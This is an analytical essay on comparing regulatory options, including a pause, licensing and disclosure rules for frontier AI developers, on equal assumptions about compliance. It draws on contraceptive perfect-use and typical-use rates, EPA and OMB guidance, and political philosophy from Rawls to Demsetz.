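# Comparing AI rules on equal assumptions about compliance

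## What a compliance assumption is and how a mismatch misleads

A compliance assumption is what an analyst assumes about how many of the people or firms under a rule will follow it. Every estimate of what a law, treaty or safety standard would achieve contains one, whether or not the analyst writes it down. It matters most when someone compares two options. If one estimate assumes full compliance and the other is based on how people actually behave, part of the gap between them comes from the assumptions rather than the options. Governments now face such comparisons over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where proposals range from a halt on training to no new law at all. The error is much older than AI, and there are better numbers on it for contraception.

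### Perfect use and typical use

Researchers measure how well a contraceptive works in two ways. The Guttmacher Institute, a US research organisation on reproductive health, defines a failure rate as the proportion of women who become pregnant within twelve months of starting a method. The typical-use rate covers all women who use the method, including those who use it inconsistently or incorrectly. The perfect-use rate covers only the women who use it both consistently and correctly. Britain's National Health Service, the NHS, gives both figures, as percentages of women who avoid pregnancy, in *How well contraception works at preventing pregnancy* (2024). Four of its methods show the range:

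| Method | Typical use | Perfect use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Implant | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Combined pill | 91% | Over 99% |
| Condoms | 82% | 98% |
| Natural family planning | 76% | 91 to 99% (estimate) |

Abstinence is not in the NHS table, but it has often come up in political argument. President George W. Bush told American high school students in 2002 that abstinence "works every single time". *Understanding 'Abstinence'* (2003), by Cynthia Dailard for the Guttmacher Institute, pointed out that this is a perfect-use figure, and that advocates of abstinence were comparing it with the typical-use figure for condoms.

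On the NHS numbers, that comparison gives abstinence 100% and condoms 82%, a lead of 18 points. The lead shrinks to 2 points if both are used perfectly. The lead under typical use was unknown because, as Dailard noted, researchers had never measured how often abstinence fails among people who intend to practise it. There was reason to think its typical effectiveness would fall well short of 100%. She cited a study in which over 60% of college students who had pledged virginity at school had broken the pledge, and the Society for Adolescent Health and Medicine later wrote in *Abstinence-Only-Until-Marriage Policies and Programs* (2017) that intentions to abstain often fail. Neither source supplies a failure rate. The 60% counts broken pledges, not pregnancies, and includes both students who decided to start having sex and students who still meant to abstain but didn't. The fair conclusion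 in 2003 was that abstinence was slightly ahead if everyone followed the method perfectly, and that the ranking under typical use was unknown.

The table also shows that imperfect use raises the failure rate far more for some methods than for others. According to *Contraceptive failure in the United States* (2011), a review of the evidence, the gap between the two rates depends on how hard a method is to use perfectly and how likely imperfect use is to result in pregnancy. In *Contraception and Birth Control Methods*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes the implant as a rod under the skin of the upper arm that releases a hormone over three years. The user has almost nothing to get wrong, whereas someone on the pill has to remember to take it every day.

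### Regimes, coverage and baselines

For rules that bind companies and states, the counterparts of perfect and typical use are full and expected compliance. Full compliance is the assumption that everyone whom a rule binds obeys it. A regime is a rule together with the monitoring and penalties that back it, so the same speed limit with and without cameras makes two different regimes. Expected compliance is the level of compliance a regime would probably get, given its costs, monitoring and penalties. A mixed comparison assumes full compliance with one option and expected or actual compliance with another.

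The compliance rate is the share of those bound by a rule who do what it requires. In *Partial Compliance Theory*, a survey of how moral philosophers treat disobedience, Kugelberg and Stemplowska observe that noncompliance varies in how widespread it is, how severe it is and why it arises. The compliance rate captures only the first of these. If nine out of ten AI developers obey a rule and the tenth trains the most dangerous model, the rate is 90%, but the rule may have achieved very little. The reasons for disobedience matter too. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (2024) that firms may disobey selectively where compliance is expensive. In that case, the compliance assumption can determine whether a rule's estimated benefits exceed its estimated costs.

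Compliance is easy to confuse with coverage, the share of the relevant activity that a rule applies to. Suppose a rule applies to 80% of the world's largest training runs, the computations that produce AI models, and 90% of the developers it binds obey it. If those developers all make the same number of runs, 72% of the largest runs conform, 8% break the rule and 20% lie outside it. "90% compliance" would be accurate but would leave out the fifth of runs that the rule doesn't cover.

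Participation refers to which states have joined a treaty. A state that stays out is not a violator, even if developers on its territory do what the treaty forbids. Dailard's pledge figures similarly do not clearly separate students who gave up on abstinence, and so left the method, from students who slipped, and so failed at it. Keeping participation separate from compliance is useful because the remedies differ. More inspectors may raise the compliance rate among members, but they have no effect on a state that never signed.

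Every option must also be compared with a baseline, which is the best estimate of what would happen without the new rule. The EPA stresses that the baseline is a projection and differs from a description of current conditions, because technology, prices and other policies will change whether or not the rule passes. The difference is large for AI because models improve from month to month, companies revise their safety policies, and existing laws take effect in stages. An analyst who compares next year under a licence with this year without one will credit or blame the licence for changes that would have happened anyway.

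This report compares four policy options for frontier AI. A pause forbids training or research above some limit for a time, so developers comply by refraining from work they could otherwise do. Licensing requires developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models, and they comply by applying for the licence and keeping to its terms. A disclosure regime requires developers to publish or report safety information but lets them decide whether to go ahead, and they comply by reporting on time, completely and truthfully. The fourth option, no new rule, relies on existing law, liability, market pressure and companies' own promises. Compliance is a problem here too, because companies can break existing laws and their own promises.

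Kugelberg and Stemplowska separate two questions that people tend to confuse in debates about such options: what a person who means to comply should do when others do not, and how to design requirements for people who will often fail to meet them. A company deciding whether to stop training while its rivals continue faces the first question. A legislature choosing among the four options mostly faces the second, and should account for the expected failures from the start of its analysis.

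### Two rules and four comparisons

An invented example isolates the effect. Rule A would prevent 100 units of harm if everyone obeyed it and 40 units at its expected compliance. Rule B would prevent 70 units if everyone obeyed it and 60 at its expected compliance. An analyst can pair these numbers in four ways:

| Assumption | Rule A | Rule B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full compliance with both | 100 | 70 | A ahead by 30 |
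| Expected compliance with both | 40 | 60 | B ahead by 20 |
| Full for A, expected for B | 100 | 60 | A ahead by 40 |
| Expected for A, full for B | 40 | 70 | B ahead by 30 |

Each mixed comparison favours the rule for which the analyst assumes full compliance. The distortion equals the difference between that rule's results under full and expected compliance. Assuming full compliance with A turns its deficit of 20 units into a lead of 40, a change of 60. Assuming full compliance with B changes the comparison by only 10 units, because disobedience reduces B's result by only 10. The error therefore gives the largest advantage to the rule that depends most on compliance.

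As long as a rule prevents more harm when people obey it than when they don't, a mixed comparison reliably shifts the margin towards the idealised side. This shift doesn't always reverse the ranking. If A had been worth 75 units at expected compliance, it would have beaten even an idealised B. A mixed comparison can also give the right answer. Someone who cares only about expected results and carelessly idealises B will still pick B, but by a margin of 30 instead of the correct 20.

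Equal treatment removes that push, but it doesn't settle which rule is better, because A leads when both rules get full compliance and B leads when both get expected compliance. Which comparison should govern a decision is a separate dispute. The economist Harold Demsetz's criticism of "nirvana" comparisons, which measure real institutions against ideal ones, points towards expected compliance. Other analysts prefer a compliance profile, which shows the value of each rule at every possible compliance rate.

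### Three meanings of "consistent"

Most people would agree that an analyst should treat the options consistently. They may have quite different things in mind.

Equal assumptions can mean assuming the same compliance rate for every rule. This can be both unfair and unrealistic, though it appears to be neither. Suppose that the harm a rule prevents rises in proportion to compliance, and that an analyst assumes 75% compliance with both rules. Rule A now prevents 75 units and rule B 52.5, so A still leads. A common rate multiplies both values by the same number, so under proportionality it can only reproduce the ranking at full compliance. If proportionality holds, the expected values in the example correspond to 40% compliance with A and about 86% with B, and a common rate removes the difference that put B ahead. Similarly, an analyst who assumed that a quarter of users make mistakes with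 every method in the contraception table would mark down the implant for mistakes its users have little opportunity to make.

Proportionality may fail too, because noncompliance undermines some rules more than others. If half of all companies file the safety reports required by a disclosure regime, the public still gets half of the reports, but a ban on a single catastrophic act could lose most of its value to one violator. So even two regimes with the same actual compliance rate might keep very different shares of their ideal value.

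A better meaning of "equal assumptions about compliance" is that the analyst uses the same account of how people behave for every rule. Suppose an analyst assumes that firms obey a rule when obeying costs less than the penalty they expect. If firms that break a rule have a 50% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, the expected penalty is $5 million. Firms would then obey a rule that costs them $2 million and ignore one that costs $20 million, so the same account of behaviour gives the two rules very different compliance rates.

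The EPA asks for this kind of consistency between the baseline and the world with the new rule, unless there is reason to believe the rule will change the underlying behaviour. In its example, if car buyers pay too little attention to future petrol costs without a fuel economy standard, an analyst should expect them to do the same with one. A shared account of behaviour can still allow for differences between the people or companies involved. *Contraceptive effectiveness* (Polis and colleagues, 2025) lists user characteristics, such as age, among the things that make a method more or less effective. Similarly, a rule that binds five large companies may be more or less effective than one that binds five hundred small ones.

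The remaining meaning is that both figures rest on the same standard of evidence, or the same degree of optimism. Two figures can have the same label and still not be comparable. The CDC puts typical-use failure at 13% for condoms and 7% for the pill, a gap of 6 points. The NHS figures imply failure rates of 18% and 9%, a gap of 9. Combining the NHS figure for the pill with the CDC figure for condoms gives a gap of 4 points, and the opposite combination gives 11. All four are typical-use figures from official bodies, but the pill's advantage is nearly three times as large in the second combination as in the first.

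Policy comparisons leave even more room for mismatched assumptions, because one option often has a compliance record and the other has none. The EPA advises analysts assessing a new rule to start from past compliance with related rules in the same sector or, if the industry has no regulatory history, with similar rules on similar firms. For its 2008 rule on lead in renovation, repair and painting work, it assumed 75% compliance, a figure it took from the construction industry's record on occupational health and safety. An analogy like that can be wrong, but other people can check it and apply the same method to the competing option. If an analyst instead compares documented failures of company promises with a hopeful guess about compliance with a licence, the comparison is lopsided even if both numbers are called expected compliance.

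### Which side the error helps

Mixed comparisons favour different camps in different cases. They favour a new rule when the analyst judges existing rules by how far firms actually obey them but assumes that every firm will obey the new one. According to the EPA, when analysts do this repeatedly for a series of tightening emission limits, they overstate the total benefits and costs because they credit each limit with some of the same actions.

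In an invented example, a group of plants emits 100 tonnes, and a regulator imposes limits of 80, then 60, then 40. Each time, the plants close only half the gap between their current emissions and the new limit, so emissions fall to 90, then 75, then 57.5. An analyst who starts each study from actual emissions and assumes full compliance with the next limit will predict cuts of 20, 30 and 35 tonnes, a total of 85. Full compliance with all three limits would have cut only 60 tonnes, and the plants actually cut 42.5.

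The opposite mismatch favours having no new rule. If the baseline assumes that everyone already obeys existing law, a rule meant to fix disobedience will seem to achieve nothing. The EPA gives the example of leaded petrol. American drivers were putting it into cars that required unleaded fuel, which raised emissions and was part of the reason for banning lead from petrol altogether. An analysis that assumed drivers were using the correct fuel would have missed the benefit of ending this misuse.

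Both kinds of mismatch can appear in arguments about AI. An advocate of a pause can assume that every developer would stop, and compare that with today's broken promises. An opponent of licensing can list every way to evade a licence while assuming that courts, customers and voluntary commitments will keep companies careful. The baseline is also hard to estimate. The EPA notes that firms sometimes cut pollution voluntarily to avoid regulation, so a new rule may change how many continue. Voluntary efforts could also weaken if the legislature decides against a rule. If an AI company keeps its safety promises partly to avoid a law, its record before that decision is weak evidence of what it will do once the threat has gone.

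## The view that every rule should be judged as if fully obeyed

In the invented example, rule A wins by 30 units if everyone obeys both rules, and loses by 20 at the compliance each would probably get. One school of thought holds that the full-compliance result should decide the comparison. This view has serious defenders in political philosophy, and American regulators use a qualified version of it as their usual starting point, though it can sound naive because nobody expects every driver to keep to a speed limit.

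### Rules that people can demand of one another

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked which principles free and equal people would choose to govern the main institutions of their society. He assumed strict compliance, meaning that the institutions are just and everyone does their part in upholding them. He took up punishment, civil disobedience and other responses to injustice later, as questions of partial compliance. He still held that people choosing principles must respect the general facts of human psychology and must not agree to terms they could not keep. The philosopher Christopher Freiman accuses him of assuming good behaviour from the state but not from the market.

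It is not obvious why advice for an unjust world should depend on a description of a perfectly just one. The philosopher May (2021), in *Why Strict Compliance?*, proposes an answer based on what people under a shared rule can demand of each other. In one example, Anne is on a train, telling someone on the phone how she will wreck a friend's relationship with lies. Bruno, a stranger in the next seat, overhears. Her plan is much worse than her phone call, but Bruno has no standing to demand that she drop it. If they are in the quiet car, however, he can demand that she end the call.

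May explains the difference using the idea of a tripwire. Passengers ordinarily have a duty not to pester one another. When Anne breaks the quiet-car rule, she suspends Bruno's duty not to pester her, and he may fetch the conductor if she refuses to stop. Her plans for her friend don't suspend that duty.

Bruno's duty to leave Anne alone therefore assumes that she is keeping the rules, and every passenger's duty to each of the others makes the same assumption. May concludes that the scheme must contain a rule for when nobody is in breach, which is to sit quietly and take no calls. Rules about sanctions come second, because nobody can identify a breach to sanction without knowing what compliance would have been. The same goes for fairness. Anne takes unfair advantage of the quiet that the others provide, but her critics can only say so if their standard of fair conduct does not already allow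 for her call.

May does not think the rule lapses as soon as one passenger breaks it, which would make it too fragile to work. A complete set of rules would also say how everyone's duties change as more people break the rule. But those additions presuppose the rule for full compliance.

This is persuasive as an account of what people owe one another, but it gives much less support to an analyst trying to predict a law's effects. May does not claim otherwise. He writes that moral arguments for particular tax codes, speed limits and workplace safety rules should not presume full compliance. His argument also covers only rules that people answer to each other for following. Passengers must buy tickets too, but they answer to the train's staff for that, and Bruno plausibly has no standing to make Anne pay her fare.

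A licence for AI developers looks more like the ticket, because developers would answer to a regulator. An agreement among rival companies or states to stop training is closer to the quiet car, because each party gives something up on the understanding that the others will too, and has a grievance if they don't. May's argument could help those parties work out which terms are fair to demand, but not how much safety the agreement would deliver.

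### Unwilling and unable

David Estlund, another political philosopher, defends demanding standards in *Utopophobia* (2020) and in earlier papers. Most philosophers accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but Estlund argues that being unwilling to do something doesn't make a person unable to do it. For example, he is very unlikely to dance like a chicken during his next lecture, but he could easily do it. A man who dumps his rubbish by the roadside still has a duty to take it elsewhere, even if he says he is too selfish to do so, because accepting that excuse would leave the most selfish people with the fewest duties.

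Perhaps the best argument for judging rules at full compliance is a practical one. An analyst who marks a rule down because firms will evade it gives those firms some influence over which rules pass. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 100 units of harm if fully obeyed, but the industry signals that it will mostly ignore it. The analyst cuts the estimate to 40, and a milder rule worth 60 is chosen instead. The industry has got the milder rule by threatening to break the strict one. Judging both rules at full compliance would keep the threat from working. But the threat may be sincere, and then choosing the strict rule would give the public 40 units of protection instead of 60.

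Estlund distinguishes a requirement to build an institution and comply with it from a requirement just to build it. A society can be at fault for failing to do both, yet building the institution may be a mistake if its members won't comply. Their unwillingness to comply doesn't excuse them, but it can be a reason to choose a different rule. An analyst can therefore accept everything Estlund says about blame and still rank policies by how people will actually behave under them.

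### Professor Procrastinate and the lax government

The argument gets harder when the government choosing the rule is also the one that will let it fail. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented a useful case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review.

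Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he ought to decline, because it matters what he would actually do after accepting. This position is called actualism. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him and only his own conduct would keep him from completing it. Both sides can agree that he ought to accept and write the review. They disagree over whether he may treat his future failure as a fixed fact when he answers the letter.

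Suppose a government is choosing between a licence and a disclosure law. The licence would prevent 100 units of harm with a proper inspectorate and 10 without one. The disclosure law would prevent 50 either way. The government can afford the inspectors but would cut their budget. On the actualist view, it should pass the disclosure law. A possibilist would object that the government is citing its own bad behaviour as a reason to do less. The objection has force, because a ministry that disliked licensing could defeat the case for any licence by planning to enforce it badly.

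It seems to me a mistake to look for one answer here that fits everyone involved.

An editor who knew the professor's habits would be foolish to invite him, whatever the professor ought to do. An outside analyst is in the editor's position and should take the expected budget cut into account. A minister who controls the budget is in the professor's position, so one who says "we would not enforce it" is admitting a fault of their own.

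Many real cases fall in between, because the people who make a government's decisions change over time. A legislature that passes a licence this year cannot bind the one that sets the inspection budget five years later. It has to plan for lax successors much as it plans for disobedient firms, perhaps by funding inspectors from licence fees. Whoever the analysis is for, the analyst should report both figures for the licence, 10 and 100, so that readers can see that 90 of the 100 units depend on a budget decision that may go wrong.

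### What official guidance asks for

Under the EPA's 2024 guidelines, analysts should in most cases start by assuming full compliance, with a baseline in which firms obey all existing rules and a policy scenario in which they also obey the new one. Analysts should then add scenarios with other compliance rates if they have evidence to support them. That evidence comes from monitors, inspections and enforcement actions for existing rules, and from past behaviour under similar rules for a new one, as with the 75% compliance rate for the lead rule.

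Next, analysts should find out why firms disobey and whether the new rule would change that. They can assume that firms will do more than the law requires, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the cheapest way to comply happens to cut pollution below the limit. If nobody knows how well firms obey existing rules, and the answer could matter a lot, the EPA suggests running the analysis against both a full-compliance and a partial-compliance baseline. Analysts must not combine the two sets of results. They should also discuss how sensitive the results are to the compliance rate.

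Assuming full compliance can make a rule look worse than it would be in practice, depending on why some parties disobey. In an invented example, four plants each cause 30 units of harm that a rule would prevent. Compliance would cost three of them 10 units each and the fourth 100. If all four comply, the benefits are 120 and the costs 130, so the rule fails by 10. If the fourth plant disobeys because of its high cost, the benefits are 90 and the costs 30, so the rule comes out ahead by 60. An analyst who simply multiplied both full-compliance totals by 75% would get benefits of 90 and costs of 97.5, and would wrongly reject the rule.

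In *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees regulatory analysis across the US government, warned against scaling total costs when high costs drive noncompliance. It advised that estimating costs separately for firms that comply and firms that do not is likely to be more accurate. OMB accepted full compliance as a reasonable default when there was no evidence to the contrary or when compliance made no difference to the outcome. Otherwise, agencies that assumed full compliance should generally try to explain why they expected strong compliance and whether a different design would increase it.

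OMB applied the same principle to repeal. If an agency argues that repealing a rule will do no harm because firms will keep doing what it required, the agency cannot also count the money firms would save by stopping.

The White House (2025) ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version, and OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Under the 2003 version, analysts should consider how far firms comply with other regulations when they set a baseline, but it has no separate section on compliance. The *Green Book*, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending and policy, tells appraisers to correct for "optimism bias" by adjusting their estimates based on how similar projects turned out. This would correct some overconfidence about compliance, but only if someone had recorded how the earlier projects went.

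### How a cut of 30 tonnes becomes 90

The EPA has a further reason for making full compliance the standard baseline, which is that it makes double counting easier to avoid. The plants that faced limits of 80, 60 and 40 tonnes can show where the extra tonnes come from. This time, suppose they make half of each 20-tonne step, so that emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 90, then 80, then 70. Three analysts study each limit as it arrives:

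| New limit | Full compliance before and after | Actual emissions before, full compliance after | Actual emissions before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Total cut | 60 | 90 | 30 |

In the outer columns, each study begins where the previous one ended, so the cuts add up to the distance between the first and last emission levels. This isn't true in the middle column. The plants are still 10 tonnes above the previous limit when the 60-tonne limit takes effect, and 20 tonnes above the previous limit when the 40-tonne limit takes effect. The analyst credits each new rule with removing this excess, which totals 30 tonnes, the difference between 60 and 90.

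The trend in the middle column is also wrong. The plants respond to each limit in the same way, but the predicted benefit rises from 20 to 40 because the backlog keeps growing. A worse enforcement record therefore makes the next rule look better. The full-compliance analyst is also wrong about the size of the cut, by a factor of two, but correctly gives the three limits equal credit.

### Testing the design of a rule

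May describes a philosophical dispute that bears on the purpose of such an estimate. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people choosing between available options don't need to identify a perfect one, just as they don't need to identify the world's tallest mountain to compare Kanchenjunga with Mont Blanc. John Simmons, defending Rawls, replied that assuming strict compliance lets philosophers compare conceptions of justice in themselves, without the complications of disobedience. May is not sure this works, because it may be a defect in a theory if people are very likely to flout the institutions it calls for.

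For policy, Simmons's reply is sound up to a point, because holding obedience constant tests the design of a rule. Suppose a pause forbids training runs above a certain size, and developers find that they can build equally dangerous models with smaller runs. The pause would fail even if every developer obeyed it, and more inspectors would not help. An analyst who began with evasion and penalties might miss this flaw.

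Assuming full compliance can also eliminate an option without a forecast of how well it would be obeyed. If a rule would prevent only 50 units of harm with everyone obeying it, and a rival would prevent 60 at its expected compliance, the rival is better. The two rules are judged on different assumptions, but the conclusion is safe because the difference favours the losing rule. This requires that the losing rule gets better as compliance rises, which was not true of the four plants. The same comparison cannot show that a fully obeyed rule would win in practice, because that depends on its results at expected compliance. Rule A would prevent 100 units at full compliance, so it could beat rule B, and better enforcement could add at most the 60 units that A loses at expected compliance.

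### Forecasts and results

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares official forecasts with what happened after rules took effect, for 25 rules mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated that of 6.

Regulation is sometimes cheaper than people fear. American industry once estimated that cutting sulphur dioxide would cost as much as $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton were selling for about $150 at the time of the study. However, total costs were often overestimated because the rules had cut emissions by less than the regulators expected. In the journal version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) traced these errors to incomplete compliance and the difficulty of setting the baseline.

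Suppose a regulator expects firms to cut 100 tonnes of pollution at $10 a tonne, for a total of $1,000, but they cut only 60. The total cost is $600, which is below the forecast only because the firms left 40 tonnes uncut. Each tonne they did cut cost the $10 the regulator predicted. For rules from the EPA and the US workplace safety regulator, Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of the cost per unit were too high about as often as they were too low. Only rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, consistently cost less per unit than forecast.

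A later project at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, also looked at benefits. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised the project's 34 comparisons across 24 rules and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Presume Much* reports that benefit forecasts were at least 25% too high in 10 of 22 cases, about right in 6 and too low in 6. Cato took this as evidence that regulators generally bungle their estimates. Morgenstern's milder wording fits the numbers better, since 12 of the 22 forecasts were about right or too low.

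These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is. The EPA itself says that retrospective studies of its rules are rare. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* lists obstacles to such studies, including scarce data and the difficulty of establishing what would have happened without the rule. The cases in Morgenstern's project are also not a random sample, because researchers chose them through competitions. Still, the studies found that benefits and costs both tend to fall short of forecasts, as one would expect if forecasters had assumed too much compliance.

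Disobedience is not the only possible explanation, though. One study in the project compared American pulp and paper mills under a 1998 rule with mills outside it. Chloroform releases fell almost exactly as the EPA had predicted. Releases of benzene and other volatile organic compounds fell by about half the predicted amount, and releases of fine particles did not fall significantly. Widespread disobedience would not easily explain the chloroform result, so the forecasters may have misjudged how the mills' changes would affect the other pollutants.

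Assuming full compliance also leaves open how firms will comply, which can matter a good deal. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* reports that for nearly 70% of the regulations it covers, firms complied in substantially different ways from those forecasters had anticipated.

The US Acid Rain Program let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Morgenstern describes a study of its results in 2002. Trading was legal and was the purpose of the scheme, but it moved permits from plants west of the Mississippi to plants in the east, where more people were breathing the air. The study estimated that health damage that year was several billion dollars higher than it would have been if plants had kept to their own allocations. An analyst who assumed full compliance and counted only tonnes emitted would have missed this increase.

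## The view that every rule should be judged by the compliance it would get

Much of economics rests on the opposite view, that an analyst should compare rules by what they would achieve among real firms and officials. On this view, rule B in the invented example beats rule A, however well A would do if everyone obeyed it. The classic argument for this view comes from a dispute about who should pay for invention.

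### Judging the singer nobody has heard

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms would spend too little on invention, so the government, or some other body that did not answer to profit and loss, would have to finance research. Harold Demsetz replied in *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969) that Arrow had examined private firms but not the alternative. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach", in which an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal and judges it inefficient because it falls short. He preferred a "comparative institution approach", in which the analyst compares arrangements that people could actually set up.

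*Alligators in Nirvana* (2019), a speech by Hester Peirce of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, illustrates the mistake with a story from the economist George Stigler. The judge of an opera competition hears the first of two singers perform with some flaws and gives the prize to the second without listening to her. The story is a little unfair to Arrow, who did discuss some problems with government finance in his last few paragraphs, as the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) acknowledges. Demsetz complained that those problems did not lead Arrow to reconsider his verdict on the market.

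Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made three mistakes likely. In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, the analyst assumes, without checking, that the alternative works. In the "free lunch" fallacy, the analyst leaves out what the improvement would cost. Arrow had noted that inventors often could not buy contracts to pass their risks to someone else, and Demsetz answered that such contracts might cost more to arrange than they were worth. Similarly, people don't call a mining company inefficient for leaving iron ore in the ground when it is too expensive to dig up. In the "people could be different" fallacy, the analyst counts ordinary human behaviour as a defect of one arrangement, as if people would be better under another. Arrow pointed out that insured people take less care, which Demsetz regarded as one more cost of providing insurance.

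An analyst who assumes full compliance with a new licence, but not with existing law, can make all three mistakes at once: failing to examine how the licensing office would run, leaving out the cost of inspectors, and assuming that firms that evade existing law would comply with the licence.

*Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Demsetz allowed analysts to use an ideal as a yardstick, provided that they measured every practical option against it. Full-compliance figures can serve as this yardstick, because how far a rule falls short of them suggests where to send inspectors.

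Free-market writers have been the keenest to use the argument, but it applies equally to anyone who idealises markets and courts. Demsetz's own closing remarks lean towards idealising markets. He thought it safe to recommend abolishing a legal monopoly because competition "operates in fairly predictable ways", whereas advocates of government remedies could not yet predict how the new institutions would behave. The warning is fair, but if an option needs a track record before anyone may recommend it, no new rule could ever be recommended, because only existing arrangements have one. The EPA's practice of borrowing a compliance rate from similar rules on similar firms seems a better response to this ignorance than a presumption against new rules.

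### The same people in office and in business

Demsetz applied his principle to officials as well. He wrote that a government is a group of people who probably dislike risk about as much as everyone else does, and who may dislike political risk even more. He thought a better postal service was technically possible and economically promising, but that politicians held back because improvements might put postal workers out of a job and lose them votes.

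Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made this a general rule of method in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They argued that an analyst should assume the same motives in politics as in markets, because people do not become more public-spirited when they move from business to government. They also argued for assuming that officials would be fairly selfish, because institutions ought to hold up when the wrong people are in charge. That worst-case assumption is a precaution rather than a forecast, and an analyst who makes it about officials should make it about company executives too.

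The legal scholar Neil Komesar added in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that markets, legislatures and courts often fail in the same circumstances. Suppose a factory's smoke does a little damage to each of 100,000 households. There are too many households to bargain with the factory, and for the same reason they are unlikely to lobby the legislature effectively. None of them has lost enough to sue. The market's failure is therefore little evidence that these households would get a good law, or that anyone would enforce it. Small harms from an AI model to millions of users could follow the same pattern, because no single user would have enough at stake to go to court or press for a strong inspectorate.

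Freiman applies the point to Rawls, who assumed strict compliance. Andrew Cohen's review of Freiman's 2017 book, *Unequivocal Justice*, presents the argument as a dilemma. If everybody does what justice requires, nobody needs a state to make them do it. If people fall short, officials will too, and the vices that made the state necessary can also make it fail. A philosopher who wants a large state to correct an unjust market has to assume that people behave badly in business but well in government.

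Freiman illustrates the problem by inventing a "Twin Rawls" who shares the real Rawls's principles. Twin Rawls gives priority to equal basic liberties and accepts only inequalities that can be justified to the worst off. But he assumes that people care about justice in the marketplace and are viciously selfish in politics, so he rejects a large state from the outset. Most readers would call that cheating, and Freiman thinks they should be equally suspicious when the real Rawls makes the opposite assumptions.

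Rawls did give a reason for the difference. Economists can explain how self-interested trade leaves everyone better off, but nobody has found a similar mechanism in politics, so a theory of just government has to assume that officials are committed to justice. This explains why a society would want such officials, but it isn't evidence that the society has them.

The first half of Freiman's dilemma is weaker than the second. Even perfectly just people need someone to decide which train car is the quiet one, and they need to know which side of the road to drive on. A state would therefore still be useful in a fully compliant society, though it might not need police.

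Cohen sketches a stronger defence of treating officials differently. People need a referee, and because they know how dangerous a bad one would be, they can select candidates who are good at ignoring private interests, punish corruption severely, and raise children to expect honest refereeing. Officials would then behave better than traders because citizens had built institutions to make them do so. Cohen expects Freiman to answer that the same flawed people would be choosing and constraining the referees. Voters are often ill-informed, and democratic politics tends to benefit a few groups while spreading the costs over everyone else.

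The logic of the referee argument seems right. An analyst can use one account of human behaviour and still predict different conduct in different jobs, just as they can predict different compliance rates for different rules. A judge who would lose a pension for taking a bribe has a reason to refuse it that a salesman may lack. Freiman's answer is still a good reply to anyone who merely assumes that the safeguards exist. An analyst who expects licensing officials to be honest should be able to name the pension rule, or another safeguard that would keep them honest, and say who would enforce it.

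Some studies have examined whether public employees differ from private ones. *Public Sector Employees* (Buurman, Dur and van den Bossche, 2009) used a large survey that let respondents choose their reward: a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity. Public employees chose the lottery ticket less often than private employees did. They chose the donation more often early in their careers, but this difference disappeared with longer service and eventually reversed. That seems to weaken the case for selecting public-spirited referees, although quite a few of the public employees who kept the reward felt that they already gave enough through underpaid work. The findings on risk conflict, since *Are Public Managers More Risk Averse* reports experiments in which public managers were no more risk-averse or attached to the status quo than private ones. Neither study shows how inspectors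 behave when they deal with a powerful company.

### From a fine to a compliance rate

An analyst who accepts all this still needs a number. The standard method goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated punishment as a price that offenders weigh against the gains from an offence. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the research on enforcement, gives the version for firms. Each firm treats a fine as a cost of doing business. Let *c* be what it would cost the firm to comply, *a* the chance that an inspector catches it if it doesn't, and *D* the fine. The firm complies if

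*c* ≤ *a* × *D*.

The compliance rate is then the share of firms whose compliance costs are no higher than *a* × *D*. To calculate it, the analyst must estimate the chance of detection, the size of the fine, and how compliance costs vary from firm to firm.

In an invented case, a violator has a 0.3 chance of paying a $10 million fine. The expected penalty is $3 million, so firms comply if complying costs them $3 million or less. A disclosure rule would cost firms between nothing and $4 million, with firms spread evenly across that range, so three-quarters comply. A licence would cost between nothing and $12 million, again evenly spread, so only a quarter comply. The table adds a larger fine, with the chance of detection still at 0.3.

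| Fine | Expected penalty | Compliance with disclosure | Compliance with licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $3 million | 75% | 25% |
| $30 million | $9 million | 100% | 75% |

The regulator could also get three-quarters of firms to take out a licence by keeping the $10 million fine and raising the chance of detection to 0.9, which would probably require many more inspectors.

The formula doesn't determine which cells of the table to compare. An analyst could compare the two rules along the top row, with the same modest fine, or along the bottom row. They could also compare disclosure with a $10 million fine against a licence with a $30 million fine, and find 75% compliance with both. This last comparison may be the right one, even though it looks rigged in favour of the licence, because a regime includes its penalties and legislatures often attach heavier penalties to licensing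 offences than to late paperwork. An analyst who uses it has to explain why this legislature would do so.

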